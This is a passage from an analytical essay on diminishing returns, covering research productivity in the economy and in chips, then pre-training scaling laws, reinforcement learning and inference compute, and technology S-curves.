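Measuring output in absolute amounts rather than growth rates does not remove the whole decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues already use absolute amounts for medicine, counting years of life saved and new drugs, and research productivity still fell in most of these comparisons.

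### Constant progress as the null hypothesis

In his Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander accepts the data but finds them unsurprising. He argues that the null hypothesis, or default expectation, should be constant growth from exponentially rising inputs, rather than the constant research productivity that the economists had used.

Alexander points out that if research productivity had stayed constant since 1930, the American economy would now grow by 50 per cent a year, because it grew by about 2 per cent a year then and the number of researchers has since risen about 25-fold. Psychology began with perhaps ten people who made ten discoveries worth a page in a textbook, but nobody expects a hundred thousand such discoveries from the roughly hundred thousand experimental psychologists working today. Even marathon records have improved no faster as the number of marathons grew from two to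 more than 800.

These examples make constant research productivity look absurd over long periods, though it was still worth testing because many economists had built models on it. But the examples show only that output grew more slowly than input, which does not establish Alexander's null hypothesis of constant progress. If discoveries rose with the square root of the number of psychologists, a ten-thousandfold larger profession would make a hundred times as many discoveries, so progress would speed up, though less than proportionally.

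Alexander considers three explanations for the pattern. Expanding fields may recruit less gifted people, universities may have become worse at supporting research, or scientists may have made the easy discoveries first. He prefers the last, because the pattern seems to go back to ancient Greece and to appear in sport as well as science. He admits that calling the pattern normal does not explain it.

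Someone at the conference objected that science must then stagnate, because the number of researchers cannot grow exponentially forever. Alexander replied that people who predict the end of exponential trends have usually been wrong, and that AI systems might one day do the research. Those failed predictions are weak evidence here, because the share of people who can become researchers is clearly limited. His point about AI is stronger, because AI systems that did research would remove that limit.

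### New technologies in place of old ones

Research on any one product might become less productive while research as a whole does not. Clancy cites Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, who argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. A study of attempts to breed faster horses would find diminishing returns but leave out the gains from cars.

Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole economy. If all growth came from inventing new products, and research on them had stayed as productive as before, a 23-fold increase in research should have raised the growth rate 23-fold. Instead, growth slowed slightly. The medical data also support this answer, because they cover several generations of treatments rather than a single method.

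Other economists had made almost the reverse argument in the 1990s. They suggested that the economy-wide figures were misleading because researchers were spreading across a growing number of products, so the number working on each product, and their productivity, might be constant. The studies of chips and crops address that possibility by examining individual technologies, where research effort grew many times over without a matching rise in the growth rate.

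The two kinds of evidence support each other, but the evidence for the whole economy is weaker because total factor productivity can change for reasons unrelated to research. Dietrich Vollrath, whose work Clancy mentions, attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving less often for work. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that research on entirely new products might be as productive as ever if almost all the extra researchers had gone into improving old ones. They consider this unlikely because they know of no economic model in which a growing population would lead to that outcome.

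### Errors in the measurement of effort

The blog Nintil re-examined the chip data and questioned the choice of companies. Intel dominates the spending, and it may have become less efficient. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its R&D 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD increased its own only 2.4-fold and later improved its processors faster. The data also include firms whose products have little to do with the frontier of Moore's law.

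Nintil therefore repeated the calculation with only TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, and its equipment suppliers. These firms do not design processors, so their R&D goes mostly into fitting more transistors into a given space. Their R&D spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after dividing by wages, and adjusting for consumer prices instead gives a rise at least as large. Nintil concludes that the result stands and compares it with the original paper's lowest estimate, which is also eightfold. But that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20, so effort in this narrower group grew by more than 10 per cent a year, faster than in the paper's main estimate.

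Errors in measuring output are harder to rule out. Clancy notes that chip companies also work on energy efficiency, which transistor counts don't measure. If an increasing share of research went toward such goals, the counts would understate what the research achieved.

The researchers themselves may also have changed. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of American researchers has fallen substantially as the profession expanded. They estimate this from earnings data, using a model in which people choose between research and other work based on where their abilities earn them more. When research employs a small share of the workforce, it attracts the people with the greatest advantage in it, and expansion brings in people with less.

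Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitory because it depends on research taking up a growing share of the workforce. Once that share levels off, it should no longer lower researchers' average ability. If they are right, the changing workforce explains some of the historical fall in productivity, and economists who calculate β from the whole fall overestimate it.

Bloom and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, which is one reason they use spending instead of a headcount. Their adjustment works only if pay reflects research ability. They also acknowledge that as more people attend university, the average graduate may become less able, in which case their wage figure would understate wage growth for a given level of ability. They got similar results using income per person instead of graduates' wages.

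Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) argued that what looks like a growing scarcity of ideas is a shortage of R&D capital, the equipment that researchers use. They counted patent applications as output and estimated how easily laboratories can replace equipment with people. They found that the two are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without more equipment. They also estimated that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1 per cent a year. If they are right, more investment could relieve the shortage.

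### Counting patents instead of growth

In all their calculations, Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from the improvement that follows, which leaves out everything that happens between an invention and its use. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of farmers who do not buy a better seed, perhaps because they have never heard of it or consider it risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

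To separate the two steps, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) linked American patents to nearly all private firms in the country from 1977 onwards. It found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among listed companies, which may explain why earlier studies of such companies were more pessimistic. Manufacturers held more than 70 per cent of patents in the 1970s and about 30 per cent in the 2010s, so a study limited to traditional industrial firms misses much of the change.

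Firms also seem to get more patents from a given percentage increase in R&D spending than they used to. A 10 per cent rise in a firm's R&D spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6 per cent more in the 2010s. These are correlations within firms, so they do not prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

Because a rise in patents could mean more trivial ones, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged around the time of the personal computer and the early internet, then fell back, but ended above their starting level. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster around 1980 and 3.7 points faster in the 2010s.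 But the part of growth unrelated to a firm's own patents declined after the early 2000s.

Fort and colleagues ran 18 tests of whether firms produced fewer patents over time after allowing for their research input, and found a clear long-run decline in only two. But one of those two used the most direct measures available, patents granted and R&D spending, and that result fits the paper's title less well.

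The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is also smaller than it looks from the titles. Patents per dollar measure the number of new ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage by which new ideas raise the existing level. In the idea production function with λ at 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to *A*^(1−β), and the growth rate per researcher is proportional to *A*^(−β). If β is 0.5 and *A*, the stock of ideas, quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many ideas but half the percentage growth. Both sides can be right for any β between zero and one, because a growing stock of ideas then raises the number of new ideas per researcher and lowers the growth rate per researcher.

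Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a rising flow of patents need not mean a rising growth rate, but add that the growth rate of the total stock of patents increased over their period. However, R&D roughly tripled, so unless the growth rate tripled too, growth per unit of research still fell. Their evidence counts against a β as high as 3.4 for ideas themselves, because patents per researcher would then have collapsed. The economy-wide figure may therefore be due in large part to whatever keeps ideas from raising output.

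Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer one possible explanation. Using data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the effect of R&D on a firm's productivity had risen sharply, and they found signs that new ideas make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. A firm can then gain a great deal from its research while the economy gains less, because part of the firm's gain displaces a competitor's. Asterisk blames markets more broadly, citing evidence that productive firms no longer win customers from unproductive ones as readily as they did.

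These explanations matter most for the whole economy and least for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on who adopts it or which firm gains market share. A patent count cannot overturn the finding that each doubling of that number took more research than the last.

### What chips imply about deep learning

Research productivity in chips fell for more than four decades while the technology improved at an almost constant rate, so the fall did not signal an imminent end to Moore's law. Productivity halved between 1971 and about 1981 and halved again by about 1991, yet the number of transistors on a chip increased roughly 90,000-fold between 1981 and 2014.

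The history of chips is direct evidence against the fourth premise of the pessimistic case, that falling returns mark a technology near its limit. However, chips are only one technology, and a famously successful one. A technology that stalled after ten years would also have shown falling research productivity, but it would not have become famous. The history of chips shows that research productivity alone cannot distinguish a technology that will soon stall from one that will keep improving.

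Moore's law has since slowed, as Alexander acknowledged in 2018, and Clancy reports that few experts expect the old rate of doubling to continue. The steady decline in research productivity did not indicate when the slowdown would happen.

The history of chips offers less reassurance about the other conclusion, that progress will slow when the inputs stop growing so fast. The chip industry could sustain its pace for so long because its research effort had to grow by only 6.8 per cent a year, taking 43 years to increase 18-fold. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used to train the largest AI models increases by the same factor in about two years.

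## Diminishing returns in the scaling laws of deep learning

Moore's law happened only once, so economists have to rely on chip companies' records to study it. Deep learning researchers can repeat their experiment by training many language models of different sizes on different amounts of data and measuring how the error falls as compute grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

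A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is its average prediction error. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5 per cent would have a loss of about 3.

Researchers train models with different numbers of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and plot each model's loss against its training compute on logarithmic axes. If the points marking the lowest loss at each level of compute form a straight line, that loss follows a power law, and the slope of the line gives the exponent.

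Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between size and training, the loss followed

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

where *C* is compute and *C*₀ is a constant. One per cent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 per cent, and ten times as much lowers it by 11 per cent. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the depth and width of the network hardly mattered. Model size and data follow similar laws, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, as long as nothing else is in short supply.

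Under the formula, enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data, but wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### Ord's Scaling Paradox

In his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord uses the exponent of 0.05 to calculate that halving the loss requires about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05), or 2^20). In the chart by Kaplan and colleagues, this is the increase needed to reduce the loss from 6 to 3. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, the data with the 11th and the number of parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires rise with a power much above 3.

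This is easy to miss on the chart because the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis only about half of one, yet both take up the same space on the page.

Ord also looks at real models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so each generation used roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19 per cent. Users could easily see the improvement between generations, but Ord thinks anyone who put in 70 times the resources would hope for at least that much improvement.

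He thinks early enthusiasts for scaling, such as the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, read the law correctly and saw that the largest experiments were still small enough that a big company could afford to make them thousands of times larger.

The millionfold figure depends partly on how improvement is measured, because the loss is a logarithm. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 0.25 to 5 per cent, or twentyfold. A millionfold increase in compute is still large for a twentyfold improvement, but "halving the loss" understates that improvement.

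### Subtracting the irreducible loss

A more serious difficulty with halving the loss is that no model can remove all of it. One continuation is nearly certain after "The capital of France is", but even a perfect predictor has to divide probability among many names after "My sister's name is". A perfect predictor's remaining loss is called the irreducible loss.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included it in their formula. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

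*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss. The *N* term is the extra loss from a model too small to capture every pattern in the text, and the *D* term is the extra loss from limited training. The reducible loss is the sum of these two terms.

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so developers must choose how to divide it between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by about 3.2 times each. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made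 shorter training look less effective than it was, and many of their models were very small.

To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion), and it did better on a wide range of tasks. The formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss about 17 per cent lower than Gopher's. Scaling up Gopher's size and data together would have taken roughly three times the compute to get the same reduction.

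The constants in the formula needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched these points poorly, partly because of rounding (β was published as 0.28, but the original paper's source file gave 0.2849) and partly because the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Stopping too early had also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

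Either set of constants lets us calculate how much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss, which requires halving both terms. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Since compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, it must grow by the product of these two factors.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
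| Irreducible loss *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term: *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| Data term: *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.4 and 0.3658 |
| Increase in parameters that halves the size term | 7.7-fold | 7.3-fold |
| Increase in data that halves the data term | 11.4-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Increase in compute that halves the reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The re-estimate is probably the better guide, even though Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from its colour only to within about 0.01. It implies that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their other two methods supported. The original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues imply about 70. The figure of 49 is also imprecise, since shifting both exponents by one standard error in the same direction gives a range of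 about 40 to 61.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the same relation in terms of compute alone:

*L* − *E* = *K* × *C*^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β)

*K* is a constant, and κ is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the re-estimate. Readers can easily confuse this exponent with the one for the total loss. Lu's chart of the reducible loss uses a κ of 0.063, which is close to the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues. With that value, halving the reducible loss would take about 60,000 times the compute.

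### Why a million and ninety can both be right

Ord's figure is the compute needed to halve the whole loss, while the lower figures are for halving only the part above the floor, which is a small share of a large model's loss. With the original constants, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.92, of which 0.23, or 12 per cent, is above the floor. With the re-estimated constants, the share is 8 per cent. Halving Chinchilla's total loss would mean reducing it to 0.96, far below the floor, so on this formula no amount of compute would be enough.

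The table starts from Chinchilla's loss and applies both laws to larger models. The Kaplan column uses only that law's slope, because the two teams measured loss on different text.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss at Kaplan's slope | Loss on Hoffmann's formula | Reducible part on Hoffmann's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 1.80 | 0.111 |
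| 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.77 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 1.75 | 0.055 |

Extrapolating Kaplan's slope to 100 times Chinchilla's compute gives a loss below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69. So the estimate that halving the loss takes a million times more compute fairly describes how little the total loss responded to compute in the models Kaplan and colleagues trained, but it does not show how much compute a much larger model would need to halve its loss.

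A shallow power law without a floor could fit so well because, over a limited range, it looks much like a fairly steep power law with a constant added. On Hoffmann's formula, the elasticity of the total loss is κ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. When about a third of the loss is reducible, the elasticity is 0.05, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. For Chinchilla, whose reducible share is 12 per cent, it is less than 0.02.

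The constant also explains why the line of lowest losses in the chart by Hoffmann and colleagues is not quite straight. Adding a constant to a power law bends the line on logarithmic axes even if the reducible part of the loss keeps falling at the same rate. Ord, who noticed the bend, concludes that scaling is even worse than a power law. That is true of the total loss, but the bend alone is not evidence that learning has become less efficient.

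The GPT series looks better when measured by reducible loss than it does in Ord's account. A 70-fold increase in compute removes 48 per cent of the reducible loss with the original constants and 53 per cent with the re-estimated ones, so each generation used enough compute to roughly halve the reducible loss. This assumes that developers divide compute well between model size and training data. GPT-3's developers did not, training its 175 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens.

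Even so, these are steeply diminishing returns. An elasticity of 0.155 or 0.178 is far below one, and three halvings in a row would take between about 120,000 and 680,000 times the compute. The lower figures support Ord's main point that each step takes many times more compute than the last. They do not support the stronger claim, which his figure of a million can suggest, that a large increase in compute achieves almost nothing.

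Neither calculation measures what a model can do. By the formula, Chinchilla's total loss was only about 2 per cent lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. A small change in loss can make a large difference to a test score, just as a small gain in accuracy per step made much longer tasks possible in the work of Sinha and colleagues.

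The 49-fold and 88-fold figures for compute also assume that developers can find 7 to 11 times as much text for each halving. If data had stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would still have had between about half and five-eighths of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

### How well anyone knows the floor

No one has observed the irreducible loss. Researchers infer it by extending a fitted curve far beyond the models they have trained, and they need it to calculate how much of a model's loss is reducible. The two fits above used largely the same training runs, but their estimates of the irreducible loss differ by 0.12, which is more than half of Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the re-estimate.

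In theory, the floor is the part of the loss that depends only on the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss exactly into this part and the model's error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. More parameters and data reduce only the error. The floor for English can vary with how much preceding text the model sees. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) includes the result from information theory that knowing more of the preceding text never makes the next token less predictable on average. A model that sees a whole chapter can therefore have a lower floor than one that sees a sentence.

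The early work reflects how hard it is to find the irreducible loss for language. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted an irreducible loss for several other kinds of data, such as images and video, and found that the rest of the loss fell as a power law in compute. For language, its summary chart plots only the total loss.

A more recent estimate of the floor is close to the loss of the best models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, given 512 bytes of context. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, so only about 7 per cent of its loss would be reducible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, at 0.682, would have about twice as much reducible loss. These figures don't settle how much models can still improve, because the paper also repeated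 its analysis with the floor set at Kimi's own loss, which would leave Kimi with no reducible loss.

A close fit does not guarantee a good extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one that keeps its exponents but combines model size and data in a way closer to Kaplan and colleagues' formula. On one full set of training runs, both formulas explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss, but when extrapolated to larger models, Hoffmann's formula had about three times the error of the newer one. When both were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, Hoffmann's formula had about six times the error of the newer one on the most distant models. The shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the formulas' precise constants suggest, and whether these laws still hold at the scale of today's largest models is a separate question.

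### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All of these laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference compute is what the model uses when it runs, and developers can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

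OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that relies on both. On AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. With the score already high, using 64 times the inference compute added 9 points, and a further increase of roughly 16-fold, combined with a better selection method, added 10.

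The announcement also contained the two charts that Ord contrasts with the one for Moore's law. They show roughly logarithmic returns to RL compute and to inference compute. In the same Forethought essay, he compares them with results from pure brute force, in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Those results form a line that is just as straight in the middle range of scores, so the straight lines for o1 can't show that it does better than brute force, though Ord guesses that it does.

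He thinks a steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence of progress. A line that only moves to the left means that every score costs developers less by the same factor. He gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. It halves the exponent in the computation needed to look ahead and so doubles the slope.

Moving along such a line can be extremely expensive. OpenAI's next model, o3, did far better than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. But its most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest setting and cost about $3,000 per puzzle. An untrained person would solve one for about $3. In a thread a few months later, Ord (2025) pointed out that the estimated cost of o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200.

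Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint from November 2025, compares the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. Since the RL line is about half as steep, matching any gain from inference takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL:

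| Increase in inference compute | Increase in RL compute with the same effect |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Ord checked the pattern against later models. In OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. With about ten times as much RL as o1, o3 could match o1's performance with a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This last check is weaker because it fits the pattern only if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3, which he assumes.

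Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, including one by Andy Jones on board games, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord's estimate is that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, or a millionfold increase in RL compute. This multiplies one rough conversion rate by another, and he calls the result an educated guess.

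Until recently, poor returns on RL did not matter much, because companies started from so little of it. Ord gives the example of a tenfold increase in RL that raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training alone. If that saves two-thirds of the tokens on every later use, it is well worth it. But once RL takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. A millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

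In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the original version of the essay from October 2025, Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end after one more tenfold increase. In the preprint a month later, he allowed for a tenfold or a hundredfold increase. He also softened his conclusion, from writing that we "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to writing that we may be losing it.

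### Replies to Ord's estimates

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this account, including that longer reasoning often gives better returns than more RL on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning productive. It disagrees about how long the costs will last and how much one can conclude from the o1 charts.

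It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third. At the fastest estimated rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. The author concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because developers train small models to imitate large ones, and the small models do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

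This is a good answer to the worry that AI will remain expensive to use, but a weaker one to the worry about diminishing returns. Like Altman's figure for falling prices, it is about levels of capability that some model has already reached.

Epoch AI has a more serious objection to the RL estimate, which is that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's preprint partly answers this by including a later version of the chart with relative numbers, which confirm that both axes cover a factor of about 100. But the slopes still come from one company's early models. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch AI expects that better methods and training tasks have since made the slopes steeper.

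The exchange rate also cannot hold for every task, because RL lets models do some things that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

Epoch AI's evidence for a steeper line comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare RL methods. By Epoch AI's reading, the best method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of a common earlier one on the compute scale the paper used. That difference is as large as the gap Ord found between RL and inference. If OpenAI had also doubled its slope, a tenfold increase in RL would be worth a tenfold increase in inference, instead of a threefold one. But the experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 or o3, so they show that the slope can change, but not what it is now at the leading companies.

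Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve with a ceiling instead of a straight line. If *R* is the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solves, then

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*b*)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *R*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *b* sets the curve's steepness. If *b* is 1, ten times *C*ₘ yields 91 per cent of the possible gain and a hundred times yields 99 per cent. These returns diminish much faster than logarithmic ones.

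The ceiling for ScaleRL was 0.61, well below a perfect score, so the limits of the test do not fully explain the flattening. But this was not a limit of RL in general, since one correction to the numerical precision of the calculations raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. Many other changes made training faster without moving the ceiling much. By Ord's own standard, a steeper curve or a higher plateau is real progress, and better methods achieved both here. The runs repeated the same 53,000 problems (approximately) many times, so a larger or more varied set might have given a different ceiling.

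*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, another reply, published on LessWrong, agrees that returns to inference are logarithmic but notes that this may matter less if there are thresholds. If a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, the thousandfold increase in cost might be worth paying. Its author does not know whether such thresholds exist.

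More recent work makes it harder to say which curve RL follows in the long run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a curve with a ceiling and a logarithmic line without one to the same training runs, and both explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and those for coding and planning varied more. Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions over a two- to threefold increase in compute, whereas Ord's estimate for one GPT generation extends the line over a millionfold increase.

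## How diminishing returns differ from exhaustion

Returns to pre-training and reinforcement learning both diminish, but the pessimistic case also assumes that falling returns mark a technology near its limit. This idea owes much to Richard Foster, a management consultant whose 1986 book popularised the technology S-curve. Foster plotted performance against the effort companies had put in. Murray (2008), in *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, a set of lecture slides from MIT's business school, explains that research productivity first rises and then falls, until performance nears a physical limit, such as the power of the wind for a sailing ship.

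### Effort and time on the same axis

One of Murray's examples, phthalic anhydride, is a real case of exhaustion. The chemical goes into paint thickeners and soft plastics, and manufacturers used to make it mainly from naphthalene. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies spent about 100 person-years looking for more efficient ways to make it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. Over the next fourteen years they spent another 70 person-years and achieved little, and eventually progress stopped.

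The slowdown alone would be weak evidence of exhaustion. Adding 70 person-years to 100 less than doubles total effort, so even logarithmic returns would have brought smaller gains than before. The chemistry is stronger evidence, because naphthalene contains more carbon than the product needs, so a pound of it can yield only about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride, however good the process. The industry could get past that limit by switching to another raw material, orthoxylene, which can yield 1.4 pounds per pound and became competitive in the early 1960s when refineries began to supply more of it.

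Deep learning has no equivalent of the carbon count. The irreducible loss comes closest, but researchers estimate it only from fitted curves, and it limits how well a model can predict text rather than what the model can do.

The business scholar Clayton Christensen examined the S-curve in 1992, using data on computer disk drives. He labelled the horizontal axis "time or engineering effort", but his data produce different curves for the two. Murray reports that the amount of data that fitted on a given area of disk grew by 34 per cent a year between 1970 and 1989, or about 260-fold in total. This growth was so steady that no S-curve appears when it is plotted against time. When the same data are plotted against engineering effort, the curve bends upwards because each unit of effort brought more improvement than the last, a rise in returns that the plot against time does not show.

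It can hide falling returns just as well. Suppose that performance follows an S-curve in total effort *E*, with a ceiling of 100:

performance = 100 × *E*² / (*E*² + 100²)

The table compares an industry that puts in 25 units of effort every year with one that doubles its total effort every year.

| Total effort | Performance | Points per extra unit | Year reached, steady effort | Year reached, doubling effort |
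|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.60 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.30 | 8 | 4 |
| 400 | 94 | 0.07 | 16 | 5 |
| 800 | 98 | 0.01 | 32 | 6 |

In the industry that doubles its effort, performance rises by 30 points in each of years three and four, although the return per unit of effort has halved. The yearly gain first shrinks in year five, when the technology has already reached 80 per cent of its limit. In the other industry the yearly gain halves much earlier, from 15 points between years two and four to 7.5 between years four and eight.

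Fast-growing effort also leaves less time to notice an approaching limit, since performance goes from 80 to 98 in two years instead of 24. Steady improvement over time should therefore do little to reassure optimists about deep learning, because signs of a limit might appear only shortly before the technology reaches it.

Christensen argued that a technology may stop improving because companies have forecast that it is maturing and moved their engineers elsewhere. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Managing the Innovation Process* calls this "reverse causality". Murray contrasts two makers of disk drives. IBM relied heavily on new components and got little further improvement out of existing ones, while HP kept refining the components it had. Someone who saw only IBM's record could have concluded that a component was exhausted when IBM had just stopped working on it.

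Foster called the S-curve a forecasting tool. Murray warns students that it is "not a magic forecasting tool", and the MIT OpenCourseWare slides end with the question of whether anyone has ever used it to make an accurate forecast.

### Three meanings of "flat"

People who call progress flat may mean that an extra unit of input adds little, that doubling the input adds little, or that performance is close to a limit. The three imaginary technologies introduced earlier show how different these claims are.

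| | Gain per extra unit between 1,000 and 10,000 units | Gain from doubling 1 unit | Gain from doubling 10,000 units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0011 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Power law | 0.018 | 4.6 | 74 | none |
| Levelling off | 0.00056 | 15 | 0.9 | 100 |

All three technologies look flat by the end when measured by the gain per extra unit, but the gain from a doubling nearly vanishes only for the one with a ceiling.

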